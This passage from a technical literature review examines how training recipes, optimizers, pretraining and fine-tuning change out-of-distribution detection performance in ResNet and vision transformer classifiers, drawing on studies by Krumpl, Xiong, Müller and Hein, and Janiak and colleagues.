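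On text, by contrast, the feature-based Mahalanobis detector was more stable than MSP. Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, eight times on three categories of news and used science and technology stories as OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis detector had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, against 11.8 for MSP, and a higher average, at 78.1% against 71.1%. All eight runs started from the same pretrained model, which may have kept their features similar.

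With this much variation, comparing optimizers takes many networks. If a detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds, as the Mahalanobis detector's did on SVHN, a difference between two optimizers with five networks each must be about nine points to be statistically significant. Detecting a three-point difference would take around 35 networks per optimizer. Common practice has improved, but it still uses fewer networks than that. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) averages over several seeds on all its benchmarks, with three pretrained networks for CIFAR-10.

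### Sharpness-aware training and newer optimizers

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) modifies each step of an ordinary optimizer. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This is meant to find a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

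*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) combines a version of SAM with adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately distorted images. It also includes a comparison without adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 with a nearest-neighbour score and six OOD sets. For a network that learns both spherical and hyperbolic features, adding the sharpness-aware step to SGD left AUROC on undistorted images almost unchanged, at 96.0% against 96.1%. For a network with only spherical features, AUROC fell from 88.4% to 86.8% and FPR95 rose from 52.2% to 62.5%. AUROC varies enough between seeds in other studies that this fall could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Both networks used special losses that shape the features directly, so a standard classifier might respond differently. Li and colleagues did not test the feature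 distribution.

Most other work on optimizers and "OOD" studies generalization, meaning whether a network still classifies familiar objects correctly when the images change in style or quality. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) covered more than 20,000 models and found that adaptive optimizers such as Adam did worse than SGD on shifted data. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compared eight variants of SAM and found that the original SAM beat an Adam baseline by 4.76% on average.

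Reading these as results about detection would be risky. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), by Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, reports that stronger neural collapse goes with better OOD detection and worse OOD generalization, so an optimizer that helps with one could hurt the other. The paper controls collapse through a regularization term and a fixed projection layer, so it does not show that changing the optimizer would have the same effect.

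Optimizers may also change the shape of features. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) analyses two-layer networks that classify artificial Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam learns more varied features and a curved boundary closer to the optimal one. A newer optimizer, Muon, makes each update to a weight matrix roughly equal in size across directions. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found that Muon's hidden features spread their variance over more directions than Adam's. In the language model GPT-2 Medium, the ten directions with the most variance held 73% of the total under Muon and more under Adam. That could change how a Mahalanobis detector weights each direction, but a more even spread of variance does not make a distribution more Gaussian. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) follows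 a path between AdamW and Muon solutions, and its OOD tests again measure how well language models generalize to other text.

A limited literature search found no study that varies the optimizer and measures both class feature distributions and OOD detection on the same networks. Zhao and colleagues connect optimizers to feature geometry, and Janiak and colleagues connect feature geometry to the performance of Mahalanobis detectors. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) comes closest to combining the two. It trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with SGD and AdamW, using 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each. It then looked for networks with similar in-distribution performance but different OOD performance and compared their feature geometry, but it studies generalization rather than OOD detection.

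## Experiments that change the training recipe and keep the architecture

Besides the optimizer, recent training recipes change the augmentation, the labels, the loss and the length of training. Together these changes have raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 80.9%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) studied how such recipes affect OOD detection. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet-1K, using eight OOD sets.

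### The 56 networks

The baseline network follows the original ResNet-50 recipe. Of the others, 22 use a different augmentation, 15 use adversarial training, 10 use longer recipes designed to raise accuracy, 7 start from contrastive or other self-supervised training, and one has random, frozen spatial filters.

Three techniques that recur in the results change the training labels. MixUp blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label by the area each image covers. Label smoothing takes a small share of the label, typically 10%, and spreads it evenly over all classes. Adversarial training keeps the labels and distorts each training image, within a limit ε, in the way that most raises the loss.

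The OOD sets include the five that OpenOOD uses with ImageNet-1K, two near-OOD and three far-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues added MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as "extreme" OOD data, along with NINCO's synthetic unit tests. If a detector had adjustable settings, they retuned them for each network on held-out ID and OOD images, so default settings that suited an older recipe can't alone explain a detector's failure on a new one.

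The table shows some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 76.2 | 3.6 | 89.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 2.7 | 89.5 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
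| Supervised contrastive loss | 77.4 | 6.5 | 79.0 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 75.3 | 2.0 | 87.5 |
| timm A1 | 80.1 | 8.7 | 84.7 |
| timm A1h | 80.2 | 43.8 | 75.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |
| Adversarial, mild (ℓ2, ε = 0.5) | 73.2 | 1.6 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial, strongest (ℓ∞, ε = 8) | 54.6 | 13.3 | 70.6 |

TorchVision and timm are two widely used libraries of pretrained networks. TorchVision 2, the second TorchVision training recipe, combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging over training. It produces the most accurate of the 56 networks, but that network has the second-worst mean AUROC.

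### Accuracy and detection

Many researchers have assumed that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues cite two studies that support this, Vaze and colleagues (2022) and Galil and colleagues (2023). Both compared many architectures but used only a few detectors, mainly MSP. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead reported a negative relation between accuracy and OOD detection performance on large-scale benchmarks.

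Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found that AUROC rises with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38) and declines beyond it (−0.082). Across all networks, the two trends nearly cancel, leaving a correlation of 0.04.

The figure of −0.082 understates the decline because the correlations use individual detectors' results, which vary for many reasons unrelated to the network. Using each network's published mean AUROC instead, the rank correlation is about −0.58 among the 27 networks at or above the baseline's accuracy. Among the 15 adversarially trained networks, it is about 0.96, compared with 0.38 for individual results.

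Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC within the augmentation, self-supervised and improved-recipe groups. The decline in AUROC comes from differences between recipes that also differ in accuracy, so it doesn't show that accuracy itself harms detection. AutoAugment and MixUp have practically the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs are more than five points apart. The timm networks A1 and A1h differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and nine points in AUROC.

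The rise at lower accuracies comes almost entirely from adversarial training, and here part of the effect is arithmetic. A detector's AUROC is a weighted average over ID images that the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong:

$$A=a\,A_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. Over the 56 networks, MSP reached an AUROC of 90.7% when the ID images were correctly classified ones and 67.7% when they were misclassified. If those two values stayed fixed, each point of accuracy would add 0.23 points to MSP's AUROC. For the nearest-neighbour detector (89.1% and 84.0%) it would add only 0.05, and for the Gram-matrix detector (89.7% on both) nothing. This fits the finding that MSP's AUROC climbs steeply with accuracy while that of distance-based detectors climbs gently.

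Lower accuracy cannot explain the whole change in AUROC. The strongest adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 22 points, which alone would lower MSP's AUROC by five points, yet the average over all detectors falls by more than 18. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they analyzed correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. Most of the drop therefore affects both groups.

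Calibration also predicts AUROC poorly, with an overall rank correlation of only −0.17, but its extreme values are informative. TorchVision 2 is right 81% of the time, so it can be overconfident by at most 19 points on average, and its calibration error of 41 must come mostly from underconfidence. Its top probability probably averages around 40%. Training on blended and smoothed labels would be expected to lower confidence in this way, which removes much of the contrast that confidence-based detectors depend on.

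### How much depends on the match between network and detector

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to split the variation in AUROC among the network, the detector, the type of OOD data (near, far, extreme or synthetic) and their combinations. If a recipe lowered the AUROC of every detector by five points, the whole drop would count as an effect of the network. If it lowered one detector's AUROC by thirty points and left another's unchanged, the difference would count as an interaction between network and detector. The interaction measures how much the best choice of detector depends on the recipe.

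| Source of variation | Share, all OOD data | Share, without near-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Type of OOD data | 34.2% | 6.8% |
| Network–detector interaction | 21.1% | 33.9% |
| Network alone | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Other interactions | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The interaction is larger than the network and detector effects combined. Including near-OOD sets makes it look smaller, because nearly all detectors do badly on them. Without those sets, the interaction's share rises to about a third (33.4% in the text of *One Model, Many Behaviors*, 33.9% in its supplement).

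This interaction is about 8.5 times as large as the unexplained variation alone would produce. However, each recipe is represented by a single network, so the unexplained variation includes only differences between OOD sets of the same type, not differences between random seeds. A reversal caused by the seed alone, like the one Fang and colleagues found for RankFeat, would therefore count as an effect of the recipe.

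The adversarially trained networks give a rough estimate of how much results vary with the random seed. Those with ε between 0 and 0.05 had almost ordinary training, so they are close to repeated runs of the baseline. Their mean AUROCs lie between 88.4% and 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the baseline. The losses of five to fifteen points under MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 are much too large for seed variation to explain. It could explain smaller differences, or a single detector's results on a single network.

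Detector rankings on different networks have an average pairwise correlation of about 0.41, calculated from the test statistic that Krumpl and colleagues report. A detector's rank on one network therefore helps predict its rank on another, but is far from enough to determine it.

### What the recipes do to the features

To find out why the accurate recipes hurt detection, Krumpl and colleagues measured the final-layer features of four networks on ImageNet's test images. The table scales their figures so that the baseline equals 1 and adds a row for the variation in feature norms relative to their average. The number of effective dimensions is the participation ratio, $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions. The last two rows give FPR95 with iNaturalist as the OOD set.

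| | Baseline | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average feature norm | 1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Effective dimensions | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2.04 |
| Spread of norms relative to their average | 1 | 1.47 | 1.68 | 2.20 |
| FPR95, largest logit | 30.6 | 57.7 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.8 | 40.5 | 58.5 | 88.6 |

Features also became sparser under CutMix and TorchVision 2. Compared with the baseline, the share of activations close to zero was several times higher under CutMix, over a hundred times higher under TorchVision 2, and about the same under MixUp.

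Krumpl and colleagues describe these changes as progressive compression, which is accurate for the overall size of the features but not for their dimensions, because TorchVision 2's features vary along twice as many effective dimensions as the baseline's. Much of the fall in variance is also a change of scale. TorchVision 2's average feature norm is about a third of the baseline's, and shrinking the features by that much would alone reduce their variance to 12% of the baseline's. The variance fell only to 24%, so the features are more spread out relative to their length.

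Some detectors tolerate changes in feature scale. If a recipe multiplied every feature by the same constant, the covariance matrix would rescale to match, and every Mahalanobis distance would stay the same. ReAct's clipping ceiling would also scale with the features, because it is set at a percentile of the network's own ID activations.

ReAct depends on a difference between ID and OOD activations. In the baseline, ID images produce nearly the same average activation in every feature, while OOD images produce lower averages that vary more from feature to feature. Clipping large values therefore affects OOD images more. This pattern fades under MixUp and CutMix and weakens further under TorchVision 2. In the baseline, ReAct's FPR95 is about half that of the plain largest logit. Under TorchVision 2, it is eleven points higher than the largest logit's, so clipping is harmful there.

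Sparsity can make SCALE ineffective in a similar way, by reducing how much $r$, the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of the largest ones, varies between images. If the largest ones are the top 15% and no image activates more than 15% of the features, the two sums are equal. Then $r$ is 1 for every image, familiar or not, and SCALE multiplies all activations by the same number. TorchVision 2 may not be that sparse, but any move in this direction makes $r$ less informative about the image.

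### Specialists and steadier detectors

SCALE nevertheless had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21. Many of these networks use the baseline recipe with milder augmentation or weak adversarial training, and SCALE does very well on them. The average depends on how many networks of each kind are included, so it may not reflect how well SCALE works on a single network such as TorchVision 2.

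SCALE, ReAct and ASH reach their best or nearly best AUROC on the baseline network, as do DICE and GradNorm, which are weaker overall. Krumpl and colleagues take this as a sign of over-specialization, because developers usually design and test detectors on this network.

The 2020 Gram-matrix detector came second, with an average rank of 6.54 and a narrower range of uncertainty than SCALE. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7% below its baseline value. The fDBD detector, by Liu and Qin, who also built a score on neural collapse, lost 2.2%. It measures how far a feature vector lies from the boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes, then divides this by the vector's distance from the mean training feature. Because the score is a ratio of two distances, a recipe that shrinks the features and the boundaries together leaves it unchanged.

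Krumpl and colleagues attribute the stability of both detectors to their weaker dependence on the absolute size of activations. They also suggest in the supplement that the Gram matrices may be stable because they use earlier layers as well as the last one. Images such as handwritten digits may be easy to recognise as unusual in an early layer but hard in the last. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

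The paper plots the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for every recipe but does not print the values. For networks trained with heavy augmentation or regularization, it recommends nearest neighbours, Gram matrices or the relative Mahalanobis distance, and does not list the plain Mahalanobis distance. A preliminary test on four vision transformers led to the same preference for distances and feature statistics over activation shaping.

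Müller and Hein's results partly fill this gap. Training a ResNet-50 with a supervised contrastive loss instead of the standard loss nearly doubled the detector's FPR95. Normalizing the features removed this increase, so most of it depended on feature length.

The spread of norms is therefore the most relevant feature statistic here. Relative to their average, norms vary 2.2 times as much under TorchVision 2 as in the baseline. But these statistics pool all the classes, so they can't separate variation within classes from differences between them. Krumpl and colleagues did not test for normality or compare class covariances, so we learn much more from the study about detection than about distributional fit.

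### How far the design isolates the recipe

Fixing the architecture removes the main confounder of earlier studies, in which a larger network could be better at both classification and detection for reasons unrelated to its training. Krumpl and colleagues also excluded networks pretrained on other data, which might have contained the classes meant to be unfamiliar.

The recipes are less cleanly separated because these are public checkpoints, and their creators usually changed several settings at once. For example, the best AutoAugment and RandAugment networks trained for 270 epochs, while others trained for 90. The timm A recipes use a different optimizer and a different loss from the baseline. When such a network detects out-of-distribution inputs poorly, the comparison can't show which setting is responsible.

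Two entries also appear to be the same network. The "StyleAugment" network and one of the networks trained on stylized and then ordinary ImageNet images have identical accuracy (74.68%) and calibration error, and their mean AUROCs differ by 0.01 points. This hardly affects the results, but a study has little control over a collection of networks that it did not train.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

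Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined the components of the TorchVision 2 training recipe. They noticed that the library's second generation of networks was more accurate than the first but worse at OOD detection. This was true of ResNets, other convolutional networks and transformers.

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the 200-class subset of ImageNet, adding one ingredient of the new recipe at a time. They call an augmentation data-based if it alters only the image and label-based if it alters the label. Data-based augmentations include Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the image, and TrivialAugment, which applies one random transformation such as a change of brightness. Label-based augmentations include MixUp and label smoothing, which they count as an augmentation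 even though it leaves the image unchanged. They also separately tested longer training, an adjusted weight decay, and weight averaging.

With the largest logit as the detector's score, the two label-based augmentations clearly reduced AUROC. MixUp lowered it from 87.0% to 84.0% and raised FPR95 from 46.9% to 57.8%, while accuracy improved slightly. Data-based augmentation and the three other changes had little effect. With the nearest-neighbour score, none of the training changes altered AUROC by more than about one point.

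Krumpl and colleagues' larger collection fits this division. AugMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and PRIME alter images in very different ways but leave labels unchanged, and their mean AUROCs are all between 88.6% and 89.7%. MixUp and CutMix, which split labels between classes, have mean AUROCs of 84.1% and 79.7%. These results support Xiong and colleagues' finding, and they come from a larger network with more classes and more detectors.

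### Why altered labels reduce the contrast in the logits

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class $j$ is $p_j-y_j$, the predicted probability minus the label. With an ordinary label, the correct class has $y_j=1$, so training keeps pushing its logit up however confident the network is. With $C$ classes, label smoothing of strength $\beta$ lowers that label to $1-\beta+\beta/C$. For $\beta=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the loss is smallest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by $\ln 9001\approx 9.1$. If the gap grows larger, training pushes the correct logit back down. MixUp has a similar effect, because no class has a label of 1 in a blended image.

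Lower logits alone would not hurt detection. If every image's largest logit fell by the same amount, or by the same percentage, the ranking of images would not change. Xiong and colleagues therefore compare the relative drop for ID images, $r_i$, with that for OOD images, $r_o$. After the change, an ID image with largest logit $s_i$ still outranks an OOD image with logit $s_o$ only if

$$s_i\,(1-r_i)\ \ge\ s_o\,(1-r_o)$$

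which is harder to satisfy when $r_i>r_o$. Take an ID image with a largest logit of 10 and an OOD image with 8. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 20%, they end at 6 and 6.4, and the detector now ranks them the wrong way round.

Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and MixUp lowered the largest logit more for ID than for OOD images, while Random Erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed it for either. Krumpl and colleagues found that, in most networks, detectors do about ten points better on correctly classified ID images than on misclassified ones. This advantage almost disappears with MixUp or CutMix, as one would expect if training holds down the logits of the images that the network classifies most reliably.

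Detection also depends on whether the network is still trained on ordinary images with ordinary labels. Blended images do little harm when added to this training, as in RegMixup, which adds the loss on blended images to the usual loss. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, RegMixup had an AUROC of 86.97%, compared with 87.00% for training without blending. In Krumpl and colleagues' collection, the RegMixup network has a mean AUROC of 88.1%, four points above the MixUp network.

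In AugRevise, Xiong and colleagues add another loss term that pushes the logits of ordinary images above those of blended ones. This improved both detection and accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The AUROC of the largest-logit score rose from 83.0% to 84.8%, that of the nearest-neighbour score rose from 80.6% to 82.6%, and accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.7%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Their other remedy, AugDelete, gives better evidence of where the damage lies because it leaves the features unchanged. It freezes everything in a trained network except the last linear layer, then retrains that layer on the training images without label smoothing or MixUp. This takes little compute, since one pass of the images through the network yields all the features, and a tenth of the images is enough to get much of the benefit.

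The table shows the results for the TorchVision ResNet-50 networks. Each entry gives AUROC, then FPR95. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of how similar an input's features are to those of nearby training images, so it uses both logits and features.

| Detector | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 83.0 / 53.0 | 72.8 / 84.8 | 83.1 / 63.1 |
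| ASH | 84.0 / 49.6 | 53.5 / 90.6 | 81.7 / 65.1 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 / 44.8 | 65.8 / 72.1 | 77.5 / 58.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6 / 52.5 | 79.9 / 55.1 | 79.9 / 55.1 |

Retraining the last layer fully restored the AUROC of the largest-logit score and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The version 2 features must therefore still contain the information this score uses to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and the old last layer was not using it. A drop in AUROC under a new recipe is not, by itself, evidence that the feature distribution has deteriorated.

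The recovery is less complete by FPR95, where the largest logit regained about two thirds of what it had lost. It also regained about two thirds of its lost AUROC in the smaller experiment with 200 classes, where AUROC fell from 87.0% to 82.8% and returned to 85.6%. NNGuide regained little more than half. Xiong and colleagues attribute the unrecovered loss to impaired features. That is plausible, especially for NNGuide, but retraining the last layer differently might recover more. The unrecovered loss is therefore only an upper limit on the loss that impaired features cause for these scores.

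ASH is the most surprising case, because Krumpl and colleagues attribute the failures of activation-shaping detectors to changes in the activations. ASH was barely better than chance on the version 2 network, which appears to be Krumpl and colleagues' TorchVision 2 network. Giving the network a new last layer recovered 28 of the 30 lost points of AUROC, although every activation stayed the same. Altered activations therefore cannot be the main reason for the loss, at least for ASH. Xiong and colleagues did not report the same test for ReAct or SCALE, whose premises concern the activations more directly, so altered activations may still explain the failures of those two detectors.

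AugDelete cannot affect detectors that use only the features, because it leaves the features frozen. The nearest-neighbour results are identical before and after, and a Mahalanobis detector's would be too, since its means and covariance come from those features. The nearest-neighbour detector also had little to recover, having lost less than one point of AUROC between version 1 and version 2. Unfamiliar images evidently lie nearly as far from the training features in version 2 as in version 1. But a nearest-neighbour detector works with clusters of any shape, so its small loss does not rule out a large departure from Gaussian classes. Testing whether label smoothing or MixUp causes such a departure would require measuring the norms and covariances of each class in Xiong and colleagues' networks, which change one part of the training recipe at a time.

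## Comparisons across pretraining and fine-tuning, in images and text

All 56 ResNet-50 networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K. Most of the strongest image classifiers are instead pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned on the classes of interest, and either stage can change the features that a detector uses. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) compared 296 vision transformers to see how much the choice of pretraining and fine-tuning matters.

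Other groups had trained all of these networks. They trained 222 from scratch on ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K, varying augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates. The other 74 started from CLIP pretraining and differ only in how they were fine-tuned. Müller and Hein tested each network on NINCO's photographs and its 17 synthetic unit tests.

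The best detectors on NINCO combined ImageNet-21K pretraining with the Mahalanobis distance and had an FPR95 below 30%. With the largest logit as the score, the same networks had FPR95s of roughly 45% to 60%. The ranking reversed on the unit tests, which should be much easier. Detectors using the largest logit passed nearly all of them, while many of the Mahalanobis detectors that did well on NINCO accepted most of the noise and single-colour images.

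### Weight decay and the fine-tuning rate

Müller and Hein published results for each of 54 ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows the Mahalanobis results averaged by pretraining weight decay and fine-tuning learning rate.

| Weight decay | Learning rate | Networks | Accuracy | FPR95, NINCO | FPR95, unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
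| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 82.7 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 83.1 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 83.1 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

A network's accuracy barely predicts these failures. Two of the networks reach 84.5% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis detector passes every unit test on one and fails 13 of 17 on the other.

Each of the 27 pretrained checkpoints was fine-tuned at both learning rates, giving 54 networks, so comparing the two versions of each checkpoint can isolate the effect of the learning rate. The higher rate gave worse results on the unit tests for all 27 checkpoints and on NINCO for 25.

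The effect of weight decay can also be isolated, because 13 pairs of checkpoints have the same augmentation and dropout but different weight decay. Before any fine-tuning, the stronger weight decay gave the lower FPR95 in all 13 pairs, both on NINCO, where it averaged 51.7% against 70.2%, and on the unit tests. If weight decay had no effect, a result this one-sided on a given test would occur about once in 4,000 tries. Each setting has only one network, but random seeds alone are very unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

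Müller and Hein suggest that stronger weight decay during pretraining gives the features a useful structure, and that a small learning rate preserves it, but they did not measure that structure in these networks. Two ViTs fine-tuned differently from the same checkpoint offer some indirect support. The augreg ViT's features later looked nearly Gaussian, while the augreg2 ViT's feature norms varied far more. The augreg ViT is probably one of the 14 networks in the table's top row, since one of those has the same accuracy (84.5%) and almost the same FPR95 on NINCO (31.9% against 31.3%). Measuring feature norms and class covariances across all 54 networks would show whether the learning rate disturbs them.

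Müller and Hein recommend a checkpoint with ImageNet-21K pretraining and strong weight decay, fine-tuned at the small learning rate. Among these checkpoints, those with higher pretraining accuracy tended to have lower FPR95 on NINCO (rank correlation −0.72).

Good detection was harder to achieve with networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Stronger augmentation improved the Mahalanobis detector on NINCO, but many of those networks still had an FPR95 above 65% on the unit tests. Strong weight decay and a small fine-tuning rate again gave the best unit-test results, though few networks did well on both NINCO and the unit tests.

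### CLIP pretraining

On the CLIP networks, the Mahalanobis detector often had an FPR95 above 90%, and the largest logit was the better score. Müller and Hein suspected that the cause was CLIP's training objective, which compares the directions of image and caption features by cosine similarity. This might give the features a structure that does not suit distance-based detectors.

Other CLIP networks do not show this failure. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz began comparing public vision transformers, including several with CLIP pretraining, in *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (2025), the first version of their 2026 geometry paper. A ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K directly after CLIP pretraining had an FPR95 of 47.6% on NINCO with the plain Mahalanobis distance. A second ViT-B, with an intermediate round of supervised training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes, reached 37.9%.

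The CLIP networks in the two studies differ in their fine-tuning recipes and possibly in their pretraining images, so we can't tell which difference matters. But a Mahalanobis detector can evidently work well on a network with CLIP pretraining, so the poor results of 2024 reflect that particular set of networks more than CLIP pretraining in general.

### Before and after fine-tuning

A Mahalanobis detector needs only features and ID labels, so one can build it for ImageNet-1K on a network that has not been fine-tuned on those classes. Müller and Hein did this with their 27 checkpoints. Fine-tuning lowered the FPR95 on NINCO in all 54 cases, but on the unit tests four checkpoints did worse after fine-tuning at the higher rate than before.

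Janiak and colleagues also applied the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to one background Gaussian. The table shows FPR95 before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K for two networks with supervised ImageNet-21K training. EVA02-B is a transformer that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Network | Test sets | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
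| ViT-B | NINCO | 64.1 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 42.5 |
| ViT-B | Average of five | 53.2 → 35.7 | 39.8 → 37.6 |
| EVA02-B | NINCO | 63.8 → 42.4 | 39.3 → 42.5 |
| EVA02-B | Average of five | 56.5 → 40.8 | 36.7 → 40.3 |

Fine-tuning appears to improve the features greatly when they are scored with the plain distance, but with the relative distance it helps the ViT-B only slightly and makes the EVA02-B somewhat worse. Most of the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar images must therefore have been present before fine-tuning, but the plain distance did not use it well.

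One likely reason is that ImageNet-21K training produces features for distinguishing thousands of classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. The relative distance largely cancels the influence of directions that do not separate the ImageNet-1K classes, and fine-tuning may reduce that influence in another way.

This does not hold for every network without fine-tuning. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, had an FPR95 on NINCO of 42.4% with the plain distance and 57.7% with the relative one.

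Comparing numbers between the two research groups is riskier than comparing them within either study. For what appears to be the same fine-tuned ViT-B, Müller and Hein report 84.5% accuracy in *Mahalanobis++*, while Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% and a NINCO error rate about nine points higher. The two groups may have prepared the images differently.

### Where the useful directions lie

Janiak and colleagues broke the distance down by direction, as Ren and colleagues had done for CIFAR-100. For each eigenvector of the shared covariance, they measured how much more OOD images added to the distance than ID images did. They also recomputed FPR95 using only some of the directions, starting from either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance ones.

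Ren and colleagues had found the useful signal in the 120 directions of highest variance, but a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K and not fine-tuned reached its best FPR95 with the half of the directions that had the least variance. Some other networks did best with a few directions, and some needed nearly all of them. A rule that always discards low-variance directions as noise would therefore help some networks and harm others.

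Greater average separation did not guarantee better detection either. A BEiTv2 network (another transformer pretrained on partly hidden images) fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K separated OOD images more widely than its ImageNet-21K counterpart, yet its FPR95 was no better and sometimes worse. A few very distant OOD images can raise the average, while FPR95 depends on how many OOD images are close enough to be mistaken for in-distribution ones.

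In CLIP networks, the features of OOD images were far from the ID data as a whole, regardless of where they were relative to individual classes. This fits the theory of contrastive losses, which concerns the features of all images together.

### Local dimension and the spread within classes

Janiak and colleagues propose two other properties of the ID features that might identify a suitable network if accuracy and average separation do not. These are the number of directions in which features vary locally and how strongly each class's variation is concentrated in its main directions.

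They measure the first with local intrinsic dimension. If features fill an $m$-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^m$. Halving the distance then leaves half of the neighbours on a line, a quarter on a flat surface, and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Let $r_j$ be the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate from $k$ neighbours is

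$$m=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

averaged over the dataset. When nearly all the neighbours are about equally far away, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimated dimension is high.

The second property comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the detector's pooled covariance matrix, sorted from largest to smallest. Janiak and colleagues fit a straight line to their logarithms:

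$$\log\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i$$

The slope $s$ is negative, and a steeper slope means the variance is more concentrated in the leading directions. In a network with 768 features, a slope of −0.005 makes the largest variance about 46 times the smallest.

Networks with a smaller product $m|s|$ tended to have better detection. For the plain Mahalanobis distance, Janiak and colleagues report a rank correlation with a magnitude of about 0.85. They print different signs in different versions of the paper but describe the same direction each time. The 2025 version gives 0.72 for the relative distance and 0.74 for the distance to the background Gaussian alone. No single measure predicted the plain distance's performance nearly as well.

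The reason for multiplying the two is less clear. The 2025 version argues that features with few local dimensions need tight classes, shown by a steep slope, while features with many local dimensions can allow good detection with looser classes. By that argument, one quantity should be high when the other is low. Minimizing the product instead favors networks in which both are low, but few local dimensions and a shallow slope would be a poor combination under the same argument.

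The correlation may also be somewhat inflated. Janiak and colleagues examined more than thirty individual measures before trying combinations, and with only about twenty networks, some combination is likely to fit well by chance. Many of the networks are also closely related, such as several versions of EVA02. A stronger test would use new networks chosen after the measure was fixed.

A more serious limitation is that these public networks differ in architecture, size, pretraining data and fine-tuning at once. Large supervised pretraining might both improve detection and lower the product $m|s|$, even if the product itself has no effect on detection.

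### Size and stretch

The 2026 version gives a more careful account of why geometry affects the score. Let $\delta$ be the deviation of a feature vector from a class mean, and $p_i$ the share of its squared length that lies along direction $i$. The Mahalanobis distance then factors exactly into

$$S=\|\delta\|^2\,W,\qquad W=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Janiak and colleagues call the two factors size and stretch. Stretch is large when the deviation lies mostly along directions of low variance.

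They define the instability of the score as the variance of $\log S$ over ID images. It has an exact decomposition:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log S)=\mathrm{Var}(\log\|\delta\|^2)+\mathrm{Var}(\log W)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\|\delta\|^2,\log W)$$

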